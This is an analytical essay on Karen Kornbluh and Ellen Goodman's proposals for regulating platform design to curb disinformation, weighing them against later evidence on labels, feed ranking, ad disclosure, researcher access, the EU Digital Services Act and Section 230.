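# "Safeguarding Digital Democracy": Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman's proposals for holding online platforms accountable

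## The authors, their texts and the case for regulating design instead of content

*Safeguarding Digital Democracy* (2020), by Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman, proposes ways to hold large online platforms accountable in the United States. Platforms here are services such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) that carry other people's posts and decide the order in which users see them. To curb disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose, Kornbluh and Goodman proposed changing how platforms work rather than having officials or companies rule on individual posts. Their proposals cover what information users get on screen, who can inspect the data, which public body enforces the rules, and who pays for the journalism that platforms distribute.

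The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a nonpartisan American organisation that works on relations between the United States and Europe, published the roadmap. Kornbluh directed its Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative at the time. She had earlier been Barack Obama's policy director in the Senate and then US ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, as she recounts in *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026). She later ran the National AI Office as Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, and she now teaches AI policy at Columbia University. Goodman is a professor at Rutgers Law School, where she co-founded an institute for information policy. She had been writing on public media since at least 2010, which helps explain why so much of the roadmap concerns broadcasting.

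Kornbluh and Goodman first argued against policing content and for a new federal regulator in their summer 2019 essay, *Bringing Truth to the Internet*. *Safeguarding Digital Democracy*, the roadmap that followed in March 2020 with the research assistant Eli Weiner as a contributor, supplies most of the evidence and the detailed proposals. On 31 August 2020 the German Marshall Fund (2020) launched the "Digital New Deal", a yearlong campaign to turn the roadmap into action plans, and added broadband access and international cooperation to its aims.

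### Design instead of content

By 2019 many governments were responding to disinformation with laws about what people may post. Kornbluh and Goodman cite Freedom House, a group that monitors civil liberties, which counted at least 17 countries that had approved or proposed restrictions on online media within a year in the name of fighting "fake news" or manipulation. They argue that removal cannot keep pace with the volume of posts and that it makes either the state or the company a judge of acceptable speech. They point to Saudi Arabia, where content moderation had become an excuse for silencing dissidents. They also expect companies that face heavy fines to take down lawful posts to be safe.

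Their alternative is to identify the platform features that make mass deception easy and change them for every speaker. Rules that require each political advertisement to name its funder, or that pause a fast-spreading post before it can spread further, apply equally to honest and dishonest speakers.

Regulating design can still involve judgments about content. A credibility label on a news source is a design feature, but someone has to judge the source before the label can appear. The roadmap would also have platforms refuse advertisements that promote misinformation about voting or public health, which requires deciding what is false. The programme is probably better described as trying to keep the government out of such decisions, many of which it hands to fact-checkers, rating firms and expert bodies.

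### What older media owed the public

Both texts compare online platforms with broadcasters and newspapers. American broadcasters use public airwaves that have room for only a few stations in each market, and Congress has held them to a public-interest standard since the Radio Act of 1927. After a scandal in the 1950s over disc jockeys who took secret payments to play records, "payola" rules required stations to disclose such payments. A station that runs political advertisements must name the sponsor, keep a public file of who paid, how much and when the advertisement ran, and offer candidates its lowest price. No company may own television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of households with a television. In 1967 Congress created a system of public broadcasting to supply what the market did not.

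Newspapers had few such legal duties, but they adopted practices that helped readers judge them, such as bylines, mastheads and the separation of news from opinion. Kornbluh and Goodman credit part of this to the Hutchins Commission, which told the press after the Second World War to accept a responsibility to society or face outside regulation.

Congress treated the internet differently. Under Section 230, which it passed in 1996, an online service is not liable for most of what its users post, so someone defamed by a post can sue its author but generally not the platform. The service can also remove or hide posts as it sees fit without losing that protection. Kornbluh and Goodman credit the law with letting people publish without asking permission when the internet was decentralised and no single company stood between speakers and their audience. But they object that a few companies have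 since taken over the media's audience and much of the advertising money that supported journalism, without taking on the media's obligations.

The classic ground for regulating broadcasters was that airwaves were scarce, but anyone can open a website. Kornbluh and Goodman instead base their case on concentration, since a handful of firms control the flow of news and, by the roadmap's figure, Google and Facebook alone took 58 percent of online advertising. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it differs from the scarcity argument, and American courts would have to accept it on its own merits. Older media provide the strongest precedent for sponsor disclosure, which was a legal duty. The precedent is weaker for newsroom standards, which newspapers adopted voluntarily. Even cable channels are exempt from some of the duties that bind broadcasters, as Kornbluh and Goodman acknowledge in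 a footnote to the roadmap.

### How a campaign exploits a platform

Platforms make money from advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their ranking systems use personal data to predict which posts each user will click, share or comment on, and show those posts first, whether or not they are accurate. Since fear, anger and group loyalty draw strong reactions, a false post can rank above a true one. Kornbluh and Goodman cite an attack in Toronto, after which a false headline describing the perpetrator as "angry and Middle Eastern" drew far more clicks than an accurate one describing him as white.

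A campaign can also fake the public's reaction to a post. If enough fake or coordinated accounts like and share it, the ranking system treats it as popular and spreads it further, which is what Kornbluh and Goodman mean by amplification. Journalists may then report on it because it is trending. Repetition helps too, because people tend to rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times, even when they know it is false, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect.

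In the roadmap Kornbluh and Goodman name five weaknesses that campaigns exploit:

- Trojan horse outlets look like news sites but hide their agenda and skip practices such as corrections and verification. In a feed, their stories sit in the same frame as those of a real newsroom. The roadmap cites a count of at least 450 partisan sites that posed as local news.
- Microtargeted advertisements reach a narrow group picked out by personal data, and often conceal who paid. In late 2019 an anti-vaccine organisation spent less than $200 on a Facebook advertisement about attention deficit disorder that led to its website. It appeared on screens 9,000 to 10,000 times, and every viewer was a woman between 25 and 44.
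- Networks of amplifiers include bots and paid trolls, but also sincere volunteers. In a "Trumptrain", users post lists of accounts, and everyone on the list follows and reposts the others. Rules against fake accounts do not catch this, because the people are real.
- Secret groups and fringe sites let a story develop where moderators rarely look and outsiders cannot, before it moves to the main platforms.
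- Inconsistent moderation leaves gaps between companies. When the activist group Judicial Watch made a false claim of voter fraud around the 2020 Iowa caucus, fact-checkers debunked it on Facebook but not on Twitter.

One of the roadmap's cases shows several of these at work. In *Targeting Greta Thunberg*, Dave, Ndulue and Schwartz-Henderson (2020) followed five smears against the Swedish climate activist across news sites, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit between July 2018 and October 2019. One linked her to George Soros, the billionaire financier who features in many conspiracy theories. The earliest trace they found was an October 2018 tweet from a Swedish account with fewer than 100 followers, which only mentioned the two together. By March 2019, a German Facebook page was criticising a post, attributed to the far-right party AfD in Bavaria, alleging that Soros was behind Thunberg.

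The item Facebook users shared most came from secretnews.fr, a French parody site. It claimed that Thunberg was Soros's granddaughter and included a photograph of her with Al Gore, with Soros's head pasted over Gore's. The roadmap reports 14,503 shares, although its opening summary describes the rumour as being that Thunberg was Soros's niece. The leading article on Twitter came from the right-wing site Gateway Pundit and claimed that Thunberg's escort worked for a group funded by Soros. Twitter users linked to it more than 18,000 times.

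Platforms did not fact-check outlets that called themselves satirical, and articles from those sites could be shared elsewhere without any notice that they were jokes. A label that stayed with the link would address this problem. The case offers much less evidence about ranking, because Dave and colleagues counted posts and shares and could not observe what the algorithms recommended or how many people saw the story. Their Facebook data left out private groups. Their totals, including 146,158 tweets on the Soros story, also include both people who spread the claim and people who rebutted it.

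### How common and how harmful is disinformation?

GMF drew its evidence of scale from NewsGuard, whose journalists grade news sites on nine criteria, and NewsWhip, which counts likes, comments and shares. The roadmap reports that total interactions had kept rising since 2016 for the ten most popular sites that NewsGuard had marked for repeatedly publishing false content. Eight of the ten were running stories on the coronavirus.

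In October 2020, the German Marshall Fund published a larger study, *New Study by Digital New Deal Finds Engagement with Deceptive Outlets Higher*, which compared Facebook interactions with two sets of sites in the third quarters of 2016 and 2020. Interactions rose by 102 percent for 396 "False Content Producers", which repeatedly published provable falsehoods. Interactions rose by 293 percent, from about 390 million to 1.52 billion, for 325 "Manipulators", which NewsGuard faulted for presenting information irresponsibly but not for repeated falsehood.

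These figures have several weaknesses. The Manipulators accounted for 84 percent of the 2020 interactions, and the largest of them by far was Fox News. NewsGuard credits Fox with correcting errors, labelling advertisements and disclosing its ownership, practices that a trojan horse supposedly lacks. Much of the growth therefore occurred at an outlet that fits the authors' own definition poorly. The researchers also applied ratings from September 2020 to the whole period, so the starting total would omit a site that spread falsehoods in 2016 but had reformed by 2020. They also counted raw interactions, and the pandemic drove up engagement with all kinds of news in 2020. By contrast, the University of Michigan's Iffy Quotient, which measures the share of the most popular articles that comes from unreliable sites, peaked in 2017.

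The trend did not last either. *Engagement with Deceptive Sites on Facebook and Twitter Dropped*, a later update from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), reported that interactions with the False Content Producers fell by 51 percent in the first quarter of 2021, to below their level before the 2016 election. GMF thought suspended accounts and changes to Facebook's feed had probably contributed. It also conceded that interactions do not always reflect how many people see a post.

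That concession matters because a later review of behavioural studies, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and heavily concentrated among people who seek it out. Untrustworthy sites drew 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious sites. Counts of engagement exaggerate the problem because what people share differs from what they read. Fake news sites received 7 percent of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data. The roadmap repeats the figure that Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but by one estimate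 their posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in the news feed.

The review's findings conflict most with the 2019 essay's account of algorithms. Kornbluh and Goodman wrote there that YouTube shows extremist content within six clicks to people who start with nonpartisan videos. Budak and colleagues interpret more recent evidence as showing that recommendations on average push people towards moderate content, and offer extreme material mostly to those who have already looked for it. Their co-author David Rothschild told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

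Kornbluh and Goodman are more guarded in the roadmap than in the essay. Citing *Network Propaganda* by Yochai Benkler and others, they accept that traditional media mattered more than social media to political debate in 2016, but argue that stories that begin online often pass into traditional media and that online falsehood erodes trust in news generally. Averages of individual exposure would not capture either effect, but the roadmap gives only examples of both and does not measure their size.

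Researchers still disagree about how much misinformation matters. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) reject the arguments that misinformation is too rare to worry about and that it has no causal effect. They conclude from their review that it forms a nontrivial part of what people encounter and can change beliefs, decisions and behaviour for the worse. The two reviews are partly compatible, since a share of 5.9 percent is both small and nontrivial, and Budak and colleagues allow that serious harm may occur among the heaviest consumers.

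The newer evidence does change where a remedy should aim. If a small minority consumes most of the false content, a label shown to everyone will mostly reach people who rarely need it, and the minority may not heed it. Budak and colleagues would hold platforms accountable for what they serve to that minority. They also want outside researchers to have the data to study it, as Kornbluh and Goodman did. GMF similarly concluded from its own figures in 2020 that adding friction to a handful of sites could sharply reduce disinformation. But adding friction to particular sites means judging them, so the more concentrated the problem is, the harder it is to solve by neutral design alone.

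### The package in three parts

Kornbluh and Goodman group their proposals under three aims, the first of which is to dampen the noise. They would extend offline protections to platforms, with clearer labels, defaults that leave choices to the user, delays on sharing, and disclosure of who pays for political advertising. They would also apply the ban on discrimination by hotels and restaurants to businesses that serve the public online, and end platforms' Section 230 protection for civil-rights violations. Under their proposals, Congress would penalise sextortion, non-consensual pornography and the publication of people's home addresses to harass them, outlaw online voter suppression, and pass a national privacy law that could restrict the collection of political views for targeted advertising.

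A tax on platforms' advertising revenue would boost the signal by funding local reporting and a noncommercial "PBS of the Internet", named after the American public television network. To create accountability, platforms would open their data to researchers, let users move to rival services, and negotiate a code of conduct with civil society. A public body would enforce the code, possibly by making Section 230's protection depend on compliance.

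## What platforms would have to show users, voters and researchers

Kornbluh and Goodman use the term "light patterns" for interfaces whose defaults inform users and leave the choice to them. They explain the idea with a dark pattern that anyone who has tried to refuse cookies on a website has probably seen, where accepting takes one click and the only other button leads to more text.

### Labels and friction

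Under the roadmap, a feed could present a linked story as news only if the outlet disclosed who funds and controls it and followed journalistic standards. An expert rating of the outlet's credibility would appear beside the story. Users would also see whether someone had altered a video or recording, and whether the platform had verified an account. People could still post anonymously on services that allow it, after registering privately.

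Goodman had doubts about labels even as she proposed them. In *Digital Fidelity and Friction* (2020), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute published a month before the roadmap, she noted studies in which warnings on false headlines had no effect on belief, or even led people to share the headlines more. Users also see a label only after the ranking system has used personal data to pick an audience likely to be receptive.

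In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of rating the roadmap recommends. In May and June 2020, they offered roughly half of their American participants, chosen at random, an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension puts a green shield beside reliable sources in search results and social feeds, a red one beside unreliable sources and a gold one beside satire. They surveyed 3,337 people twice and tracked the browsing of 968.

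After about three weeks, the researchers found no measurable shift towards reliable sites and no improvement in trust in the media. They could rule out even small effects on belief in popular false stories about the coronavirus and Black Lives Matter. Most people had little room to improve, since more than 65 percent of those tracked had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial.

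For the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, however, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4 percent during the trial and by 8.6 percent in the two weeks after the extension stopped working. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only roughly a hundred people. The result justifies a larger trial among heavy consumers of false news, but it is too early to expect much from labels across a whole platform. The trial also does not show whether a gold shield would stop readers from mistaking parody for news, which was the risk with the satirical story that called Greta Thunberg a relative of George Soros.

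Notices of altered video depend on someone detecting the alteration. Goodman discusses a bill that would have required deepfake creators to add a permanent watermark, but she doubts that such marks could ever be universal or impossible to remove. The roadmap instead proposes public research funding to improve detection.

Because labels may fail, Goodman puts more weight on friction, meaning a delay or extra step before content spreads. Older media were slow by nature, which gave audiences time to think. Broadcasters still delay live programmes by five to seven seconds, and the New York Stock Exchange has halted trading during sharp price swings since the crash of 1987. A platform could ask users "Are you sure you want to share this?", or pause a post once it reaches a set circulation so that a person can review it. WhatsApp had already limited bulk forwarding in 2019.

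A pause at a fixed threshold treats every post alike, but the review that follows depends on the post's content, because the reviewer must compare it with the law and the platform's rules. Kornbluh later moved further from neutrality at an October 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*, 2022). She proposed circuit breakers for sensitive content in subject areas with a high potential for harm, which would require somebody to choose those subjects.

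Goodman's evidence for friction is indirect and comes from research suggesting that people resist misleading messages better when they have time to deliberate. Friction may reduce careless sharing, but it seems less likely to stop the volunteers in a "Trumptrain", who repost each other's messages out of loyalty and would presumably make the extra click.

### Who ranks the feed

In their 2019 essay, Kornbluh and Goodman wanted platforms to let users sort their own feeds, much as shoppers sort shoes by price or heel height. The roadmap would also turn algorithmic recommendations off by default and let users pick a system, such as chronological order. Platforms would need users' consent before sharing their data with outside companies, testing content on them or targeting them. Defaults matter because most people keep them. In a 2023 survey of active American X users, 76 percent were on the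 algorithmic feed, which was the default.

The largest test of a chronological feed gives this proposal little support. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 election. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either to keep the normal feed or to see the newest posts first for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

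So a chronological default could increase exposure to the sources that the roadmap wants to hold back. But the experiment has limits. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that a user's friends found through the algorithm and shared. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* objects that the experiment could not show how ranking changes what people choose to post. Facebook had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues noted in a 2024 reply in *Science*, so the normal feed probably contained less misinformation than usual.

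A study of X found a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation, because X let users switch feeds themselves. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

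Users exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which seems to explain the result. If so, a new default would do more for people just joining a platform than for long-time users. However, Gauthier and colleagues did not randomise which feed people used at the start. The minority who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence than other users, or have more left to discover.

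The right default may also vary by company. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did, but audits summarised in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) found that X's ranking amplifies low-credibility content. The commercial cost of a chronological feed is also uncertain. In a simulation described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), it raised engagement in about a third of the months.

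Kornbluh and Goodman would also require large platforms to be interoperable, meaning that they must open technical connections to outside services on fair terms. Users could then take their contacts to a rival, as early Instagram users did with their Twitter and Facebook friends. Or they could stay and let another company or a charity rank their feed.

Researchers have since built working versions of such ranking tools. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested one on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, people who saw less of this hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*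 (2026) compared five alternative rankers in a larger field experiment and reports that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement.

These results are more encouraging for the roadmap than those for chronological feeds. They also show that alternative rankers would need legal support, because a browser extension is of little use inside a phone app. But the researchers chose rankers meant to calm people down. In an open market, some users would choose a ranker that makes them angrier, and each new service would need access to personal data.

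### One advertisement, from buyer to archive

Suppose a chemical company sets up a group called Clean River Families to attack a presidential candidate. The group wants to show its ad to 8,000 young mothers in two Wisconsin counties.

The platform would first have to find out who is paying. Kornbluh and Goodman borrow the idea from "know your customer" rules, under which banks check clients' identities to prevent money laundering. Clean River Families would have to name its funders, and the platform would have to verify the answer. Without this step, voters would see an accurate but useless notice that Clean River Families paid for the advertisement.

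The Honest Ads Act, which senators first introduced in 2017 and Congress has not passed, would require this notice. It covers platforms with at least 50 million monthly users, and applies to ads about a single issue as well as ads about candidates. Platforms would also have to put each ad in a public file, with its intended audience, number of views, dates, price and the buyer's contact details. Kornbluh and Goodman would add the data used for targeting, include posts by influencers whom candidates pay, and make the file searchable by software. They had seen Google's and Facebook's voluntary archives malfunction days before a British election.

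Two competing proposals would limit how narrowly platforms can target political advertisements. Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the Federal Election Commission, proposed allowing targeting no narrower than one level below the candidate's constituency. In a presidential race that level is the state, so Clean River Families would have to address everyone in Wisconsin. John Borthwick, a technology investor, proposed only a minimum audience of 50,000 people. The group could meet that minimum by adding young mothers from elsewhere in the state, still selected using personal data.

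Weintraub's limit is therefore much stricter in national races. In a town of 20,000, though, her limit would still let a candidate advertise to one district, while a minimum audience of 50,000 would prevent any advertisement confined to the town. Kornbluh and Goodman do not choose between the two. They worry that either could hurt small campaigns that need targeting to raise money, and suggest giving all candidates the platform's lowest price, with further discounts for reaching a broad audience.

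Some deceptive advertising would still escape disclosure. According to Goodman's Knight Institute paper, the Honest Ads Act's archive covers only advertisers who have spent more than $500. The anti-vaccine group that reached thousands of women for less than $200 would be left out if it bought no other ads. The 2019 essay proposed a better solution, a public file of every advertisement on large platforms, so nobody would have to decide which ones are political.

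Companies can also respond to such rules by refusing political advertisements. In 2018, Google stopped accepting those covered by Washington State's disclosure law, and it did the same in Canada before the 2019 election. Google and Meta ended political advertising in the European Union in 2025, when new EU rules on it took effect. This protects voters from microtargeting, but it also deprives little-known candidates of a cheap way to reach them.

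### Can the state compel disclosure?

Goodman called disclosure "a light lift" under the First Amendment because it adds information instead of suppressing it. American courts have been more skeptical. After the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites to publish who bought each political advertisement and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. Newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled for them. The court objected that the law forced publishers to speak and burdened those who carry political advertisements instead of those who buy them. It added that the law missed much of the Russian campaign that had prompted it, because that campaign relied heavily on unpaid posts.

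A California law required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to express views on contested subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce the requirement, but companies must still publish their terms of service.

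The best legal defense of disclosure rules starts with *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld rules that make political advertisements name their sponsors, so that voters know who is speaking to them. The court in the Maryland case ruled only on the newspapers before it and did not decide how the law applied to social media. A law would stand a better chance if it covered a few very large platforms, put the main duty on the ad buyer and required only facts such as price and reach. Moderation reports are harder to defend, since a company cannot count the disinformation it removed without first defining it.

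Frischmann and Benesch's *Friction in Design Regulation* proposes treating a required delay like limits on the hours or volume of a street protest, which courts allow if they apply regardless of the message. That argument could work for a uniform delay, but not for one confined to sensitive topics. A rule against algorithmic ranking by default faces a further difficulty because the Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treated a platform's choices about its feed as expression when they apply the company's own standards. The Court left open whether the same holds for an algorithm that only responds to what users do.

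### A flight recorder for platforms

After an aeroplane crash, regulators use data from the flight recorder to improve safety rules. Kornbluh and Goodman want similar data to be available after a disinformation campaign. Platforms would give researchers, civil society or a public agency their records of policy changes, moderation decisions and traffic, along with an archive of the campaigns they had taken down. All companies would report in a common format and protect users' privacy. Goodman would also include the experiments that platforms and advertisers run on users.

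Outsiders now learn much of what they know about platforms by chance. In her 2021 testimony, Kornbluh said that Facebook's researchers had created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother from North Carolina. Within days, Facebook recommended pages linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The public learned of such research that autumn from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company.

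Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, made the fullest case for a legal right of access. In *Platform Transparency* (2022), he told senators that companies would behave better if they knew outsiders could check their work, and that Congress could not regulate sensibly without data. *Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) supports the first claim with cases in which platforms changed policies, products or staffing because of what transparency had revealed.

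Persily spoke from experience as a co-founder of Social Science One, an independent project through which Facebook agreed to share data with academics. Within weeks of the project's launch, a privacy group complained to regulators, citing Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an academic. Facebook then added statistical noise to the data, which made it less useful. Its staff later discovered that the data set left out users whose politics Facebook had not classified, about a third of the American population. Some researchers had already published papers based on it.

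He concluded that companies will not share data unless the law makes them, because they will always expect sharing to do them more harm than good. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill he helped to shape, would require public reports on advertising, algorithms and widely shared posts. Facebook had disabled the accounts of a New York University team studying its advertisements, and the bill would protect researchers who collect public data. Vetted researchers could also work with sensitive internal data under federal supervision, to learn which groups saw what, when and why.

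Critics have a fair point about privacy, which Harper (2022) pressed on the same senators in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure*. Persily accepts that unlimited transparency would also help manipulators get around a platform's defences. He would keep the most sensitive data in a secure setting and punish researchers who try to identify individuals.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a plane crash is obvious, whereas people disagree about whether a disinformation campaign has happened. Records of what users saw cannot show what they would have believed had they not seen it. The feed experiments could address that question because researchers changed what people saw, so a right to run experiments may matter as much as a right to read the records. Better data could also weaken the reformers' case if it confirmed that people mostly seek out harmful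 content themselves.

In a 2022 paper for GMF, Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned of "audit-washing", in which a company commissions a weak audit of its algorithms to reassure the public. They wanted clear rules on who conducts an audit, what it covers and which standard it applies. Goodman then joined the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency as an adviser and worked on its AI accountability report of March 2024, which recommended independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems. The report extended the roadmap's idea well beyond social media, but it was advisory and gave outsiders no right to a platform's data.

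### The European version

The European Union has made much of this compulsory. Since 2023, its Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling but need not make it the default, so the law is closer to the 2019 essay than to the roadmap. These platforms must also keep a searchable archive of all advertisements, and no platform may target advertisements using sensitive data such as political opinions, even if the user consents.

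The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to collect public data from the largest platforms. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, which is close to what Persily wanted for the United States. The law does not generally require platforms to slow sharing. But in February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the rules for the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay were addictive by design and broke the law.

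The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three failings much like those the roadmap was meant to prevent. X sold blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. Its advertising archive left out basic facts, including who had paid for the ads. It also obstructed researchers who wanted to collect public data. TikTok avoided a similar penalty by promising to fix its archive. The Commission also made preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made research access too difficult.

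X has challenged its fine in the EU's General Court. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision, which is longer than most American presidential campaigns last.

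## The code of conduct, the regulator and the threat to legal immunity

Kornbluh and Goodman wanted platforms in the United States to negotiate rules with civil society groups, and a public body to hold the platforms to those rules. This arrangement is looser than the European Union's, in which the European Commission enforces duties that legislators wrote into law. In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from imposing many of the rules Kornbluh and Goodman had in mind.

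### From a negotiated code to a penalty

All the large platforms would follow the same code, so that a campaign stopped on one service could not continue on another. The code would specify how companies carry out new legal duties, such as those on political advertising, and cover matters that the government is not allowed to regulate directly. For example, Kornbluh and Goodman want it to set how quickly accredited fact-checkers must work and what happens to a post they judge false. A user who objected to a removal could present evidence to a tribunal, cross-examine witnesses and receive written reasons.

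Independent monitors would check the platforms' moderation logs and traffic against the code. The public body would publish the results to embarrass platforms into complying, and could take enforcement action if that failed. In the toughest version of the plan, a platform that did not enforce the code would lose its protection under Section 230.

Kornbluh and Goodman divide the work this way because they think each party would fail alone. Companies focus too much on the market, agencies move too slowly, civil society lacks money and data, and courts act only after the harm is done. They had also seen voluntary talks fail at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. The consortium sought industry-wide "Do Not Track" rules, but privacy advocates and advertisers could not agree on them.

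A threat to immunity would give companies a reason to agree to a code. It is less clear what would happen if civil society groups refused to sign a weak one. The roadmap makes the agency a backstop for the "creation" of the code as well as its enforcement, which suggests that government officials could write and impose one if the two sides failed to agree.

### The Digital Democracy Agency

In their 2019 essay, Kornbluh and Goodman judged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, too weak for the job. It had 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at the British data regulator and 110 at the Irish one. It had five full-time technologists and no chief technologist. Its powers to fine companies and write rules were limited, and its mandate was to protect consumers and competition, but disinformation also threatens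 elections.

Kornbluh and Goodman proposed a Digital Democracy Agency that would use the working methods of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The agency would publish its data, do its own research, and write and enforce rules, revising them often, as software developers revise code. To keep companies from capturing it, the roadmap adds crowdsourced complaints, disclosure of everyone its staff meet, salaries high enough to attract engineers, and strict limits on lobbying by former employees. By 2020 they would also have accepted an existing agency with enough authority and expertise.

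These safeguards protect the agency from companies but not from the White House. The 2019 essay calls for independence from the executive, but in June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In March 2025 Donald Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Control of a regulator with power over the platforms' immunity would be valuable to any president who wanted friendlier coverage online.

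### When a platform would lose protection

Kornbluh and Goodman opposed repealing Section 230 from the start, because they expected platforms without it to block posts aggressively. In their 2019 essay, they suggested that the agency study a "modest claw-back" instead. Large platforms would become liable for knowingly promoting unlawful content or activity that threatens or incites violence, clearly amounts to harassment, or constitutes commercial fraud. Platforms could earn a safe harbour by adopting detailed, appealable procedures for disrupting coordinated campaigns of that kind.

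The roadmap offers a wider menu:

- Platforms would keep their immunity only if they enforced the code of conduct.
- They would lose it for advertisements. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge would go further and remove it for all content that earns the platform money. Kornbluh and Goodman consider that category hard to define, since a targeted post on Facebook may go on to spread through ordinary sharing.
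- They would lose it for violations of civil-rights law.
- Under a test from the law professor Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, they would lose it if they encouraged illegal content or failed to take reasonable steps against it.

Congress had already made an exception to this immunity in 2018, for platforms that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, removing lawful speech. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, although the law's sponsor, Senator Rob Portman, described it as a success.

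Kornbluh became less enthusiastic about changing Section 230. *Bulldozing the Public Square*, from October 2020, calls for transparency, circuit breakers and updated civil-rights and campaign-finance rules, but does not propose changing the immunity. A year later, in *Karen Kornbluh Written Testimony* (2021), she told senators that the FTC could treat any breach of the code as a violation of consumer protection law, with making immunity conditional on the code now a further incentive.

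*Disinformation, Radicalization, and Algorithmic Amplification* (Kornbluh, 2022) calls Section 230 reform "a blunt instrument". Kornbluh expected negligence suits to take years to establish what a platform should have done, and thought companies would meanwhile either delete too much or wait for the courts before doing anything. She was still open to targeted reform if Congress paired it with transparency and consumer protection. Her proposed code of conduct had become voluntary, and the FTC or the government's standards institute would help draft it. The change probably reflects what Congress would pass as much as a change of mind, since she wrote that new legislation was unlikely.

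### A broken promise about voting

Suppose a platform has signed a code that requires it to remove false voting instructions within a day of a complaint. A week before an election, a post tells residents of Milwaukee that they can vote by text message. Hundreds of users report it, the platform does nothing, and 200,000 people see it. Monitors find the same failure in thousands of other cases, so the agency declares a breach and the platform loses Section 230 as a defence.

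If a voter who texted her vote and stayed at home sues the platform, she still has to name a law that it broke. Even the author of the post might escape liability. A jury convicted Douglass Mackey in 2023 over similar images aimed at Hillary Clinton's supporters, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

The platform would be even harder to sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court found Twitter and Google not liable for extremist content on their services, without ruling on Section 230 (KFI AM 640, *Supreme Court Rules Twitter, Google Not Liable For Extremist Content*, 2023). The families of terrorism victims had failed to show that the companies knowingly gave the attackers substantial help. The voter could allege negligence, as Kornbluh thinks police officers wounded at the Capitol on January 6 might. But she lost a vote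 and was not physically injured, so a court would probably be reluctant to find that the platform owed her a duty of care.

The county clerk would pose a greater legal risk to the platform. If another viral post falsely accused her of shredding ballots, she could sue for defamation, even though her case would have nothing to do with the rule the platform broke. As a public official, she would have to prove that the platform knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A cautious company would respond by deleting accusations against officials, including true ones.

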